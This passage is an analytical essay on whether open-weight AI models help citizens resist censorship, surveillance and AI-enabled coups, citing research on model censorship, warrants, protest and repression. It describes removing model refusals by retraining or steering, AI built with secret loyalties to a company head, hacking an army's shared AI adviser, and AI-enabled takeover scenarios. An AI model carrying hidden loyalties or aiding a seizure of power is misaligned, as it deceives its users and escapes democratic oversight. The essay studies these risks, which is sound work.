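If companies stopped publishing weights, people could try to pool their hardware and train a model themselves. Stanley counted progress on this among his reasons for hope. The main difficulty is communication between the chips. In ordinary training, many chips each process some of the data, work out how the weights should change, and combine their results before starting the next step. A model with 72 billion parameters has well over 100 gigabytes of weights at the usual precision, so the chips would have to exchange huge amounts of data many thousands of times. Home internet connections, unlike those inside a data centre, are too slow for this.

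Engineers get around the problem by letting the machines work separately for longer. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind gave each group of chips its own copy of the model, which it trained for hundreds of steps without communicating with the other groups. The groups then averaged their changes to the weights, updated the shared model and started again. In a test with eight groups, the method worked as well as ordinary training while using 500 times less communication. Later systems cut the traffic further by sending only the largest changes, rounded to a few bits each.

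The models trained this way have grown quickly. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on one trillion tokens using machines on several continents. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens in a run that anybody with suitable hardware could join. The model's developers called the run the largest of its kind when they published the report in March.

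A common rule estimates training compute as six operations per parameter per token. For Covenant-72B that gives

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 operations,

about eight times as much as for INTELLECT-1. The table compares this with figures from Epoch AI, which labels its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

| Model | Release | Training compute (operations) | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
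|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B (open-weight) | July 2023 | 8.1 × 10^23 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 12 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | About 140 |
| Grok 4 (closed) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | About 1,000 |

The volunteers' run used less compute than Meta used to train Llama 2-70B three years earlier. Because methods have improved, the same amount of compute now produces a better model than it did in 2023, but frontier developers have those methods too.

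Most households also can't take part in these runs. In the simplest arrangement, each participant trains a full copy of the model, which takes much more memory than running it. For a model with 72 billion parameters, each participant needs a server full of data-centre chips. Engineers can divide a model among several participants, but then those machines have to communicate constantly. In practice, these runs let universities, small companies and wealthy enthusiasts cooperate without one large data centre.

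The later stages of training may suit scattered machines better. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Most of the work is inference, which Ord notes is much easier to spread across different places than training is. Volunteers could generate the attempts at home and send back only the results. But they would still need someone to have published a good open-weight model for them to improve.

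### Is parity necessary?

An advocate can concede that the state has better models and far more hardware, and still argue that citizens only need AI that is good enough for what they want to do. For example, if a citizen's model can translate a police order accurately, the translation is no worse because a better model exists elsewhere.

This is plausible for jobs with a fixed standard, such as translating, searching a large set of documents, writing ordinary software or preparing a routine legal complaint. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. Moonshot reported that K3 scored 95.0 on a test of searching for information, compared with 94.2 for Fable 5. On a legal research test run by an outside company, K3 scored 44.2 and Fable 5 scored 49.5. Neither legal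 score is high enough to justify going to court without having a lawyer check the work.

Compute is less of an obstacle when the job is limited. Suppose a journalist obtains a million pages of government records, with about 500 tokens on each. A home computer running a small model that reads 2,000 tokens a second would get through them in about three days. A ministry could do it in seconds, but the longer wait would not make the journalist's article less accurate.

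The state doesn't always need the best model either. If 50 million people each wrote 5,000 tokens of messages a day, a government that intercepted them all would have 250 billion tokens a day to read. At the journalist's speed, that would take about 1,450 home machines, less than 0.2% of the 946,000 in the comparison with Colossus 2. Sorting messages by whether they criticize the government is also a job with a fixed standard, and a small open-weight model might do it well enough. A four-month lag doesn't protect people from surveillance that was already possible with last year's models.

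The argument that open models are "good enough" is much weaker when two sides compete, because the standard then depends on the opponent. A defender has to find a vulnerability before the attacker uses it, and a person in hiding needs methods that the latest tracking systems can't defeat. An open-weight model can still help. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 as part of its defence, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, said that the systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, called this overstated because attackers adapt faster than institutions such as hospitals can. Hugging Face also has expert engineers and plenty of computing power, so its experience is weak evidence of how a local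 newspaper would cope.

For some work, nobody has a good enough model yet. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. When a model meets that standard, a government able to use the best closed models will probably have it months before citizens can download an equivalent. Those months would matter most in a fast seizure of power. If a government entrenched itself gradually over several years, citizens would have time to catch up on any fixed task, provided that somebody kept publishing new models they could download.

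## What can citizens do with AI that no one else controls?

An open-weight model several months behind the frontier can still help people against a government if they can use it to learn what the government hides, ask questions privately or check what officials do. The case is strongest for privacy. Retraining removes much but not all of the censorship built into some models, and the best-documented examples of people using AI to scrutinize a state mostly involve small, specialized models rather than language models.

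### Getting censored information out of a model

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari et al., 2025) collected about 10,030 English questions that DeepSeek's R1 censored and that three American models did not treat as harmful. R1 censored them even when run on private hardware, so the censorship was in the weights as well as on DeepSeek's website. In 97.3 percent of cases it gave a stock answer favourable to China, for example that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times. Users can mistake such an answer for fact, whereas after a refusal they would at least know that something was missing.

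The censorship also had gaps. R1 showed no sign of censorship when the researchers asked it to summarize or translate 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, so a model that won't explain a massacre may still help someone read an account of it. Another Chinese model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 questions when it ran locally, but was much stricter on its official website. People could therefore avoid most of QwQ-32B's censorship by downloading it.

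With R1, citizens needed a retrained version to avoid censorship. Perplexity released one, R1 1776, on 18 February 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Perplexity open-sources r1-1776, a uncensored DeepSeek r1 variant* (2025). Perplexity had identified about 300 censored topics and retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts about them. On its model page, *R1 1776*, the company claims that the new version answers accurately and matches the original in mathematics and reasoning. Naseh and colleagues put all 10,030 questions to R1 1776 and found no censorship.

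They were less impressed by R1 1776's accuracy. They had found a way to make the original R1 answer the questions too, and for 600 of them, two OpenAI models judged which answer was more accurate. One rated the original more accurate in 58 percent of cases, and the other in 62.5 percent, though AI judges make mistakes too. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional democracy that he had signed but not written. Officials could easily discredit an activist who repeated that answer.

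Compressing a model can bring back censorship that had been removed. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler et al., 2025) tested a smaller, 70-billion-parameter R1 1776. The model refused ten groups of topics that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party when each weight was stored in eight bits to save memory, but it refused none of them at full precision. Perplexity had been running the compressed version in its own service for programmers and fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. People at home often compress models even further to fit their hardware, so they can't assume that tests of the full version apply to the compressed one.

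Later work has tried to remove censorship without retraining. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) adjusted the internal signals of one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models as it ran. The model's refusal rate on political topics fell from 92.35 percent to 23.82 percent, but it still refused harmful requests. The same method can make a model refuse topics it used to discuss, so a ministry with the weights could use it to build a censored version for schools or state media.

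A model that no longer refuses to answer may still give false answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) tested two Qwen3 models on 90 questions that they tended to answer falsely, on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. Because the models sometimes answered correctly, the researchers concluded that they knew the facts but had been trained to suppress them. Several techniques, including training the models to be honest about unrelated subjects, made the answers more truthful, but none eliminated the falsehoods. The models were good at recognizing their own false answers when asked to check, so a careful user could at least get a warning.

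Hobbyists also share "uncensored" versions of many models, altered to remove their tendency to refuse requests. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) found that these versions keep a bias about Taiwan that depends on which Chinese characters the user types. The original models can have the same bias. On one test of views about Taiwan's sovereignty, Kimi K3 passed all ten first-stage questions in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, but only one in the simplified characters used in mainland China. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, found that some Chinese models still gave politically correct answers by Beijing's standards after Japanese companies had retrained them.

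Some of the bias comes from training text, and a developer may not know it is there. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* found that models describe governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. The study tested models in the languages of 37 countries and traced Chinese state media into a widely used training dataset (Princeton SPIA, 2026). American models learn from such data too, and removing their refusals doesn't correct the bias.

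People who can choose among models can check for political censorship and bias by comparing answers from models made in different countries and in different languages. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, found that models from outside China refused fewer political questions than Chinese models did and answered more accurately. The same model can also answer differently depending on the language. The US standards agency NIST found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but 7 percent in English. Comparing offline models doesn't help with recent news, because they contain no information about events after their training.

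### Keeping questions private

When people run a model on their own computers, no company has a record of the conversation that the government could demand. Police have begun to ask chatbot companies for such records. In 2025, a federal court in Maine issued the first known US search warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, in *U.S. v. Hoehner*, according to Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025). *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) explains that investigators wanted to identify the administrator of websites that hosted images of child sexual abuse. The FBI later used a warrant to get a known suspect's conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Few people would object to a warrant in a case like Maine's, but investigators can ask for an activist's records in the same way.

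OpenAI publishes how many requests it receives from governments for user data. These requests can cover content, meaning what users write and what the model replies, and non-content data, such as names and email addresses.

| Requests to OpenAI | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| For non-content data | 57 | 224 | 620 |
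| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |

The latest figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. Requests for content grew elevenfold between the first period and the last, but they are still very rare for a service that more than a tenth of humanity uses every week. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, which affected 84 accounts. Anthropic received two such requests in the same period, covering eight accounts, and complied with both. Anthropic reports US national security demands separately, after a year's delay and only as a range, which was 0 to 99 for 2024.

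A judge normally has to approve access to user content. OpenAI (2025) requires a warrant or its equivalent for it, except in emergencies, but accepts a subpoena for a user's identity. Federal agencies can issue some subpoenas without a judge's approval. The Department of Homeland Security has sent them to technology companies to identify people who criticized the government, attended protests or documented the work of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), according to the digital rights group EFF (2026). When a few of those people challenged the subpoenas in court, the department withdrew them before a judge could rule. The Justice Department has also tried to unmask critics of ICE on Reddit and X, and a lawyer told Bloomberg Government that some of her client's posts contained little more than swearing at the agency. These cases involve social media, but chatbot companies hold similar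 details about their users.

An agency could also require an AI company to identify everyone who had typed a particular prompt. Pfefferkorn (2026) warns about these "reverse prompt" warrants in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*. Police have used similar warrants to seek the owners of all phones near a given place. These grew to more than a quarter of the US warrants Google received, until Google changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. People who run a model locally get the same protection without waiting for a company to change its systems.

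Running a model locally still leaves some privacy risks. In the Maine case, the suspect told an undercover agent about his use of ChatGPT, Gizmodo reported, and he could have made the same mistake with a model on his own laptop. Police who seize an unlocked computer can read saved conversations, and spyware can copy new ones as the user types. A local model that searches the web leaves traces with the sites it visits, and the site that supplied the model may have a record of the download.

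### Checking what the government does

Stanley hopes that language models will let reporters and citizens search "overwhelming volumes of government or corporate data". The cases with clear results are mostly older and involve simpler kinds of AI. In 2017, the journalist Peter Aldhous of BuzzFeed News used machine learning to look for government surveillance aircraft. He trained a small model on the flight paths of nearly 100 planes he had already linked to the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, and ran it on public tracking data for about 20,000 others. It led reporters to surveillance planes flown by other agencies and by military contractors. It also flagged some skydiving planes, which also fly in circles, so reporters had to check each result. Such a model runs on an ordinary computer, so no AI company could have stopped the investigation.

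Volunteers in Brazil have done similar work on public spending. Their project, Operação Serenata de Amor, began in 2016 and was paid for by donations. They wrote open-source software to look for suspicious expense claims by members of Congress, such as an unusually expensive meal or claims from two distant cities on the same day. In early 2017, the volunteers reported more than 600 claims to the lower house, but it was up to the house to decide whether to recover the money.

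AI can also help people document abuses. The Syrian Archive collected far more video of the war than its staff could watch. With the artist Adam Harvey, it developed software called VFRAME to find footage of cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Few clear pictures of these weapons were available, so the developers trained the software partly on computer-generated images. Groups that do this work have good reason to run such software on their own machines, because a video that identifies a witness could get that person killed if it reached the wrong people.

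The evidence that AI helps people challenge official decisions is weaker. In 2016, the founder of DoNotPay, a British chatbot, claimed that it had helped drivers overturn 160,000 parking tickets in London and New York. The company later advertised its service as a robot lawyer. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company of never testing whether the service's work was as good as a lawyer's, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. DoNotPay also ran the service itself, so its users did not control the AI. Language models are more flexible than the early chatbot, but American courts have penalized people for filing documents that cited nonexistent cases generated by a model.

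What people find matters only if somebody acts on it, as with the photocopied Pentagon Papers. A government can weaken this kind of oversight without restricting anyone's AI, by closing its records or ignoring complaints.

### Lessons from the internet

People had similar hopes for the internet. In "Liberation Technology" (2010), the political scientist Larry Diamond argued that digital communication could help citizens report news, expose wrongdoing and organize. One of his examples was Sun Zhigang, a young man who died in police custody in China in 2003. After an outcry online, the government abolished the detention rules police had used to hold him. Diamond knew that states could use the same tools for control, and thought the outcome would depend more on people and institutions than on technology.

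In *The Net Delusion* (2011), Evgeny Morozov accused Western governments of assuming that the internet naturally favoured the oppressed. He argued that most users wanted entertainment more than politics, and that dictators could use the internet to censor, spread propaganda and watch their opponents. After the 2009 protests in Iran, for example, the authorities posted photographs of protesters online and asked the public to identify them. Later events supported much of his warning. By 2025, the research group Freedom House had recorded 15 consecutive years of decline in global internet freedom.

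*Liberation Technology* (Manacorda and Tesei, 2020) found that mobile phones led to more protests in Africa between 1998 and 2012, but mainly during economic downturns, when people had more to protest about. The study compared phone coverage with protests in small areas across the continent. Areas with good coverage might differ from others in many ways, so it also compared areas with more and less lightning, which damages phone equipment and slowed the spread of coverage in some places.

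*Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) studied the demonstrations that followed Russia's disputed 2011 election. A 10 percent increase in the number of people in a city using VK, the main Russian social network, raised the probability of a protest by 4.6 percent and the number of protesters by 19 percent. VK seemed to increase protest by helping people coordinate rather than by spreading criticism of the government. It increased support for the government overall.

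*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) had the broadest data, combining surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries with data on the spread of mobile internet from 2008 to 2017. On average, better access made people less approving of their government, partly because they learned about real corruption. The effect appeared only where the government did not censor the internet, and it was larger where the traditional press was censored. In Europe, populist parties benefited, but other opposition parties did not. Losing confidence in a corrupt government doesn't always make a country freer, though it may be a healthy reaction.

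These studies support a limited version of Diamond's hope, but they are weaker evidence for local AI. Phones and social networks helped because they connected people and brought them news, and an offline language model does neither. But it keeps working when a government censors or shuts down the network. It can translate a leaflet, explain the law or help someone write software, though people still need another way to find each other.

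### How quickly could people switch?

Most people don't use AI that they control. Perplexity's page for its open model R1 1776 listed 57,030 downloads in a month, while ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. For now, open models are mostly the escape valve that Stanley described, and their value depends on how many people would use them.

The best evidence comes from attempts to get around internet censorship. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave university students in Beijing free software that unblocked the foreign internet and followed nearly 1,800 students for 18 months. Access alone did not lead them to seek out politically sensitive news. Students who were also encouraged to read foreign news for a few months kept reading it afterwards, and their knowledge and political views changed substantially. Many people may likewise ignore an uncensored model until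 they have a reason to try it.

A sudden ban can lead people to seek out tools the government does not control. China blocked Instagram during the Hong Kong protests of September 2014. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, Hobbs and Roberts (2018) found that many users responded by getting software to bypass the block, and then began to visit other forbidden sites too. Shutting down a popular chatbot might similarly drive people to open models. Having the company slightly adjust the chatbot's answers would probably provoke much less of a reaction, because most users would not notice.

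People have already changed AI services for political reasons. Pfefferkorn notes that downloads of Claude surged after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. But those users moved to another closed service, which takes only a few minutes. Moving to a host that runs open weights is nearly as quick, but running a model on one's own computer takes longer to set up. On a connection of 100 megabits a second, downloading a 60-gigabyte model takes about 80 minutes, and the 1.4 terabytes of Kimi K3 would take about 31 hours. Anyone without a suitable computer would have to buy one first, possibly at the same time as everyone else. If the government had already cut off the internet, only people who had already downloaded a model, and those they could reach in person, would have one.

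A skilled minority could pass on some of the benefits. A journalist who uses a local model to uncover corruption can publish the story for readers who have never used AI. A programmer can turn a hard-to-use model into an app for everyone. Information spreads less easily between friends. In the Beijing experiment, the students passed on only a little of what they had learned. Open access for a few people would therefore do much less without newspapers or other ways to reach an audience.

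Privacy is harder to share, because a journalist's local model does not hide the questions that readers type into ChatGPT. People who use local models may also attract suspicion if few others do. The US Naval Research Laboratory faced a similar problem with the technology behind Tor, a network that hides who is visiting which website. If only government agents had used it, anyone who saw Tor traffic would have known that it came from an agent, so the network had to be open to the public. In the same way, a dissident with a local model would be safer if millions of people used one for homework and tax returns.

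## Would wide access stop a coup or a police state that has its own AI?

Citizens can use open models to read censored history or look for corruption, but a ruler who wants to seize power, or who already runs a police state, will have AI too. Wide access would help most against a ruler whose advantage comes from having better AI than everyone else, and much less against one who relies on soldiers, police and prisons, particularly if machines begin to replace the soldiers and police.

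### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organization Forethought, describes three developments that would let a very small group take over a country. Each depends on AI far more capable than the models of early 2025.

One is AI that is openly loyal to a single leader. Even dictators need soldiers and officials, who may refuse an order, but machines that replaced them could be loyal to one person. In one of the report's scenarios, an army threatened by a rival country rushes to buy robot soldiers. The developer trains them to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so they follow some illegal orders.

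Wide access to AI would do almost nothing to stop a coup or a police state that has its own AI. A robot soldier obeys because of its training and its place in the chain of command, and citizens can't change either with the AI on their laptops. A journalist might use AI to find the contract for buying the robots and warn people about it, but somebody with authority over the army would have to act on the warning.

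Another route is AI with secret loyalties, which appears to serve its users while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI company is most likely to arrange this. If AI did most of the company's research, its head could tell the AI to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to their successors, including any that the army later bought.

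Outsiders can search for hidden loyalties in models whose weights they have. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers hid an objective in a model and asked several teams to find it. The teams that could search the training data succeeded, while a team that could only ask the model questions failed. Open weights let outsiders do more than ask questions, but developers rarely publish the training data along with the weights. An army would also probably adapt a model using classified material, so outsiders who inspected the public version could not be sure that the army's version had no hidden loyalties.

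Wide access could still help people check very good AI, since they may need very good AI to do it. Davidson and colleagues worry that if one project got far ahead, nobody else would be competent to inspect its models. But if newspapers, courts and ministries all built on the same few published models, a loyalty hidden in one model could spread to many institutions that seem independent.

The remaining route is exclusive access, in which a few officials or executives have much better AI than anyone else for planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. Davidson and colleagues argue that if everybody had these abilities, a small group would find it hard to take over, because others could keep it in check. They would widely share AI that gives strategic advice, but they would still keep AI that designs weapons away from the public and have several government bodies oversee it.

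### Would public models arrive in time?

Even against exclusive access, public models help only if people get them before the seizure of power is complete. In simple terms, the condition is

*T* > *H* + *L* + *S*

where *T* is the time between the plotters' first use of a new ability and the point at which nobody can reverse what they have done. *H* is the time a developer uses a model internally before releasing it, *L* is the open-weight lag, and *S* is the time people need to get the open model working.

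Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind a closed model from the closed model's public release, but insiders have it before then. Davidson and colleagues note that Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. If insiders have a three-month head start, the lag after release is four to seven months, and people need one month to set up the open model, the total wait is eight to eleven months from when insiders get the closed model.

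Suppose a president gets sole use of a new model in January 2030 and tries to weaken the courts and the opposition. The president uses it to find gaps in the rules on appointing judges, prepare lawsuits against selected opponents and write messages for different groups of voters. Replacing enough judges takes two years, and the next election is almost four years away. By December at the latest, the opposition has an open model as good as the one the president started with. The opposition then has three years before the election to use its model to examine decrees and answer the lawsuits. The president has a newer model by then, which still helps in persuading voters, but it can't invalidate a sound legal argument against a decree.

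This pace is realistic for gradual entrenchment. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Davidson gives Venezuela as the best example of a healthy democracy that became authoritarian step by step. Hugo Chávez became president in 1999, and by 2020 people widely considered the country authoritarian. A leader with that much time could also cut off the supply of new open models.

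Suppose that in January 2030 a government AI project fully automates its own research. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate from Davidson's own work that there is a 40 percent chance better software alone would then produce about three years' worth of progress in four months. Three years separated GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, from ChatGPT. If progress is that fast, by May the project's AI can find flaws in the army's autonomous vehicles that no earlier model could find. The president uses it to disable some of the vehicles in one night and take command of the rest, as in another of the report's scenarios.

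The whole seizure takes less than five months, so even a wait of eight to eleven months is too long. The actual wait would be far longer, because open developers who had not automated their research would need about three years to make the same progress. The 40 percent figure is one researcher's forecast of something that has never happened, and it leaves a 60 percent chance of slower progress. But anyone who expects wide access to prevent a sudden AI-enabled coup has to assume that progress will not speed up this much, or that open developers will speed up too.

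### Cameras, records and police

Even if citizens had models as good as their government's, the government would still have soldiers, weapons, prisons, cameras and identity records. A citizen could run the same facial-recognition software as the police, but it would be of little use without footage of the street and photographs linked to names. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2018 a police department in the Chinese province of Heilongjiang ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

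Beraja and colleagues tested whether such systems help a government prevent unrest. They combined nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats (of a boycott, for example) from 2014 to 2020. When unrest rose in a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, the police there bought more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. Because unrest is one reason police buy this AI, simply comparing places with more and less of it would be misleading.

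The researchers used the weather to get around this problem. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, local weather, such as rain and thunder, affects whether people in a given place also protest, and the police cannot control it. The researchers estimated how much unrest each prefecture's weather would normally produce, then checked whether the same weather produced less unrest where the police had already bought more AI.

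| What a prefecture had already bought more of | Change in the effect of weather that favours unrest |
|---|---|
| Facial-recognition AI for the police | About a quarter smaller |
| AI and high-resolution cameras for the police | About half as large |
| Cameras alone for the police | No effective reduction |
| Facial-recognition AI for other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | No significant change |

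"More" means an increase of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much places differ. AI for hospitals and schools made no clear difference, which suggests that police use of the technology mattered, rather than local officials' general enthusiasm for technology. But police decided where to buy AI, so the places that bought more may have differed in some way the researchers didn't measure. In two of the four versions of the main test, the result was statistically significant only by a lenient standard. Beraja and colleagues also say they don't think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

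If the findings are right, police could already suppress some unrest with AI that predates ChatGPT, and giving citizens the latest language model would not have taken that ability away. Other governments can get it too, since Chinese firms became about three times as likely to start exporting after winning a police contract in a place with recent unrest.

A year after police departments bought AI, they were also hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is a small change compared with an army of robots, but both reduce the number of people a government needs to control the streets, and so the number who might refuse to do it.

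### When soldiers refuse

The best-known evidence that refusal matters comes from research on protest movements. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) compared violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, mostly attempts to overthrow a government or free a territory. Their dataset covered 323 campaigns (Harvard Gazette, *why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change*, 2019), and they concluded that nonviolent campaigns had been more than twice as effective as violent ones.

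Their explanation is that more people are willing and able to join a nonviolent campaign. A large movement can disrupt a country and win over the regime's supporters, including members of the armed forces. According to a review of *Why Civil Resistance Works* in E-International Relations, defections by security forces raised a campaign's chance of success by 60 percent. But soldiers tend to rally behind the government when protesters attack them.

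Chenoweth also found that governments have almost always given way when at least 3.5 percent of the population took part in a campaign at its peak. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) quotes an organizer who calls this "kind of a golden rule" among activists. In the United States, 3.5 percent would be about 12 million people.

Critics have raised serious doubts about the comparison between violent and nonviolent campaigns. In April 2026, Chenoweth and Stephan published a list of errors and corrected tables. That month, in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) argued that the book had misreported some results in favour of nonviolence. They also found that modest, reasonable changes to the statistical models altered other results. They concluded that the data give no clear basis for saying that nonviolent campaigns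 are much more effective, but stressed that they had not found nonviolence to be harmful.

The evidence on defections is also disputed. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) calls the evidence that nonviolent campaigns cause more defections "limited and mixed", partly because researchers have lumped different kinds of disloyalty together. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since soldiers may abandon a government because it is already losing. If police crush a protest in its first week, researchers may never count it as a campaign, which would make protest look more successful than it is.

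The case against automated forces doesn't depend on which side of this dispute is right. Even if peaceful campaigns work no better than violent ones, a ruler whose soldiers refuse to shoot is at risk of losing power.

### Forces that would not refuse

Soldiers may side with protesters because they have relatives in the crowd or fear standing trial if the government falls. Neither reason applies to robots. Twelve million protesters could still embarrass the government and stop traffic, but they couldn't make robots switch sides, no matter how many of them had chatbots.

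Bahrain came close to the same situation with human forces. The government had recruited many of its police from Pakistan and other countries, so they had few ties to the people they policed. When a large share of the population joined protests in 2011, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent forces to help the government, and the monarchy survived.

A ruler would not have to automate the whole army. Davidson and colleagues note that 60 troops overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Small groups can succeed if no one else intervenes. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson suggests that secret control of a tenth of an automated force might be enough if the other nine tenths did nothing during a crisis.

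Strikes would also lose some of their force. Davidson recalls that a military government in Ghana eventually returned power to civilians because it could not run the country without the cooperation of an unhappy public. If AI could do the work of civil servants and dock workers, a ruler could ignore more of their demands. Replacing these workers would require machines far more capable than today's.

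Some human checks could survive automation. Armies will still need technicians to repair and supply their robots, at least at first, and those technicians could refuse to work. But there would be fewer of them than there are soldiers now, so a ruler could choose them more carefully. Developers could also train military AI to refuse illegal orders, and it might do so more reliably than frightened young conscripts. Whether developers do this will depend on the people who write the army's contracts and rules, and very little on how many citizens have access to AI.

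### Cheap drones

Advocates of wide access can reply that ordinary people are getting some military power of their own. Cheap drones seem much more like Orwell's rifle than chatbots do. In Ukraine, small drones that cost a few hundred dollars have destroyed tanks worth millions. If an enemy jams a drone's radio link, a target-recognition model small enough to run on the drone can steer it over the last stretch.

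Myanmar is a good test of this reply, because its army took power in a coup in February 2021. Resistance groups had no air force, so they converted commercial drones to drop explosives, and the drones helped them overrun many army posts in an offensive that began in October 2023. The army then bought large numbers of drones and jamming equipment, and by 2025 it was taking back some of the towns it had lost. Orwell thought a cheap weapon helps the weak only while the strong have no answer to it, and in Myanmar the army found a partial answer within about two years.

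The supply of drones can also be interrupted. Most small drones and many of their parts come from China. In April 2022 the largest maker, DJI, suspended sales to both Russia and Ukraine, although its drones still reached both armies through other sellers. An AI model can be copied for free, but a resistance movement has to replace each drone it loses. Ukraine can use millions of drones because it has a government, factories and foreign funding.

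Drones may also undermine the more common way of defeating a dictator, which is to persuade soldiers to change sides. If Chenoweth and Stephan are right about why soldiers do this, fewer will join a movement that drops explosives on them. Drones are most useful to people already fighting a civil war, which most opponents of a would-be dictator would like to avoid.

A plotter could use drones too. In one scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, the government tries to break up a company with a monopoly on advanced AI. The head of the company orders its robots to build an army of tiny drones, which attack military and government leaders and then patrol the capital. Large populations had an advantage when fighting depended on rifles, but drones that fly themselves shift that advantage to whoever owns the most factories.

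### Coordination and exposure

The other main reply is that people who can organize quickly and expose a plot make repression harder. This fits what researchers know about coups. On AXRP, Davidson describes Naunihal Singh's theory, from the book *Seizing Power*, that plotters win by convincing soldiers that the coup has already succeeded. Few soldiers want to fight their own colleagues, so most join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that the army supports them, which can become true if nobody contradicts the announcement.

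On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, broadcast live from his phone on the way there and asked citizens to come. Crowds gathered, many soldiers held back, and within about three hours 190 lawmakers had voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it before dawn.

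The defeat of President Yoon's martial law in South Korea supports the advocates' point about coordination but gives them less reason to rely on AI. People stopped Yoon with phones, a working network and a legislature willing to meet at midnight. The soldiers' reluctance also helped a great deal, and machines programmed to clear the building might not have hesitated. The crisis lasted only about six hours, so people could only have used tools they already had.

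AI might help people expose a plot while it is still being prepared. They could use a local model to search purchase records for an unexplained order of robots, or to compare a minister's statements with leaked documents, without alerting a chatbot company. But plotters can also use AI to confuse people. They could produce hundreds of convincing fake videos of generals pledging support in the first hour, before anyone has time to check them. In another of the report's scenarios, most of an army relies on the same AI adviser, and a few officers hack it to tell everyone that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded.

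That plan would be harder to carry out if officers used several AI advisers from different developers, some of them running on the officers' own machines, because the plotters would have to break into all of them. This is one of the clearer cases in which having many independent models would help, though an offline model would have no information about the night's events.

Exposing repression restrains a ruler only if it threatens something the ruler cares about, such as votes, foreign trade or the loyalty of the police. A ruler who has stopped holding elections and uses machines for policing has less to lose, so exposure does more to prevent a police state than to bring one down.

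### Help for plotters

Wide access could also make coups more likely. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Anthropic considered it too dangerous to release publicly, so it gave the model to selected organizations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, to let them repair their systems first. Some people who worry about AI-enabled coups were uneasy about one company deciding who could defend themselves, and about open models later gaining the same abilities. A handful of people might then be able to carry out an attack on a country's communications or power supply that once took a large team of specialists, and they could time it for a moment of crisis, such as the night of a disputed election.

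Disruption alone doesn't put anyone in power. Hackers who black out a capital still have no soldiers to occupy it, and the army may restore order without them. The danger is greater when the plotters already have some force or authority. A colonel with 60 loyal troops could use an open model to silence the commanders who might send other troops to stop him. A president could secretly attack the country's own power grid, blame a foreign enemy and declare an emergency, as happens in one of the report's scenarios.

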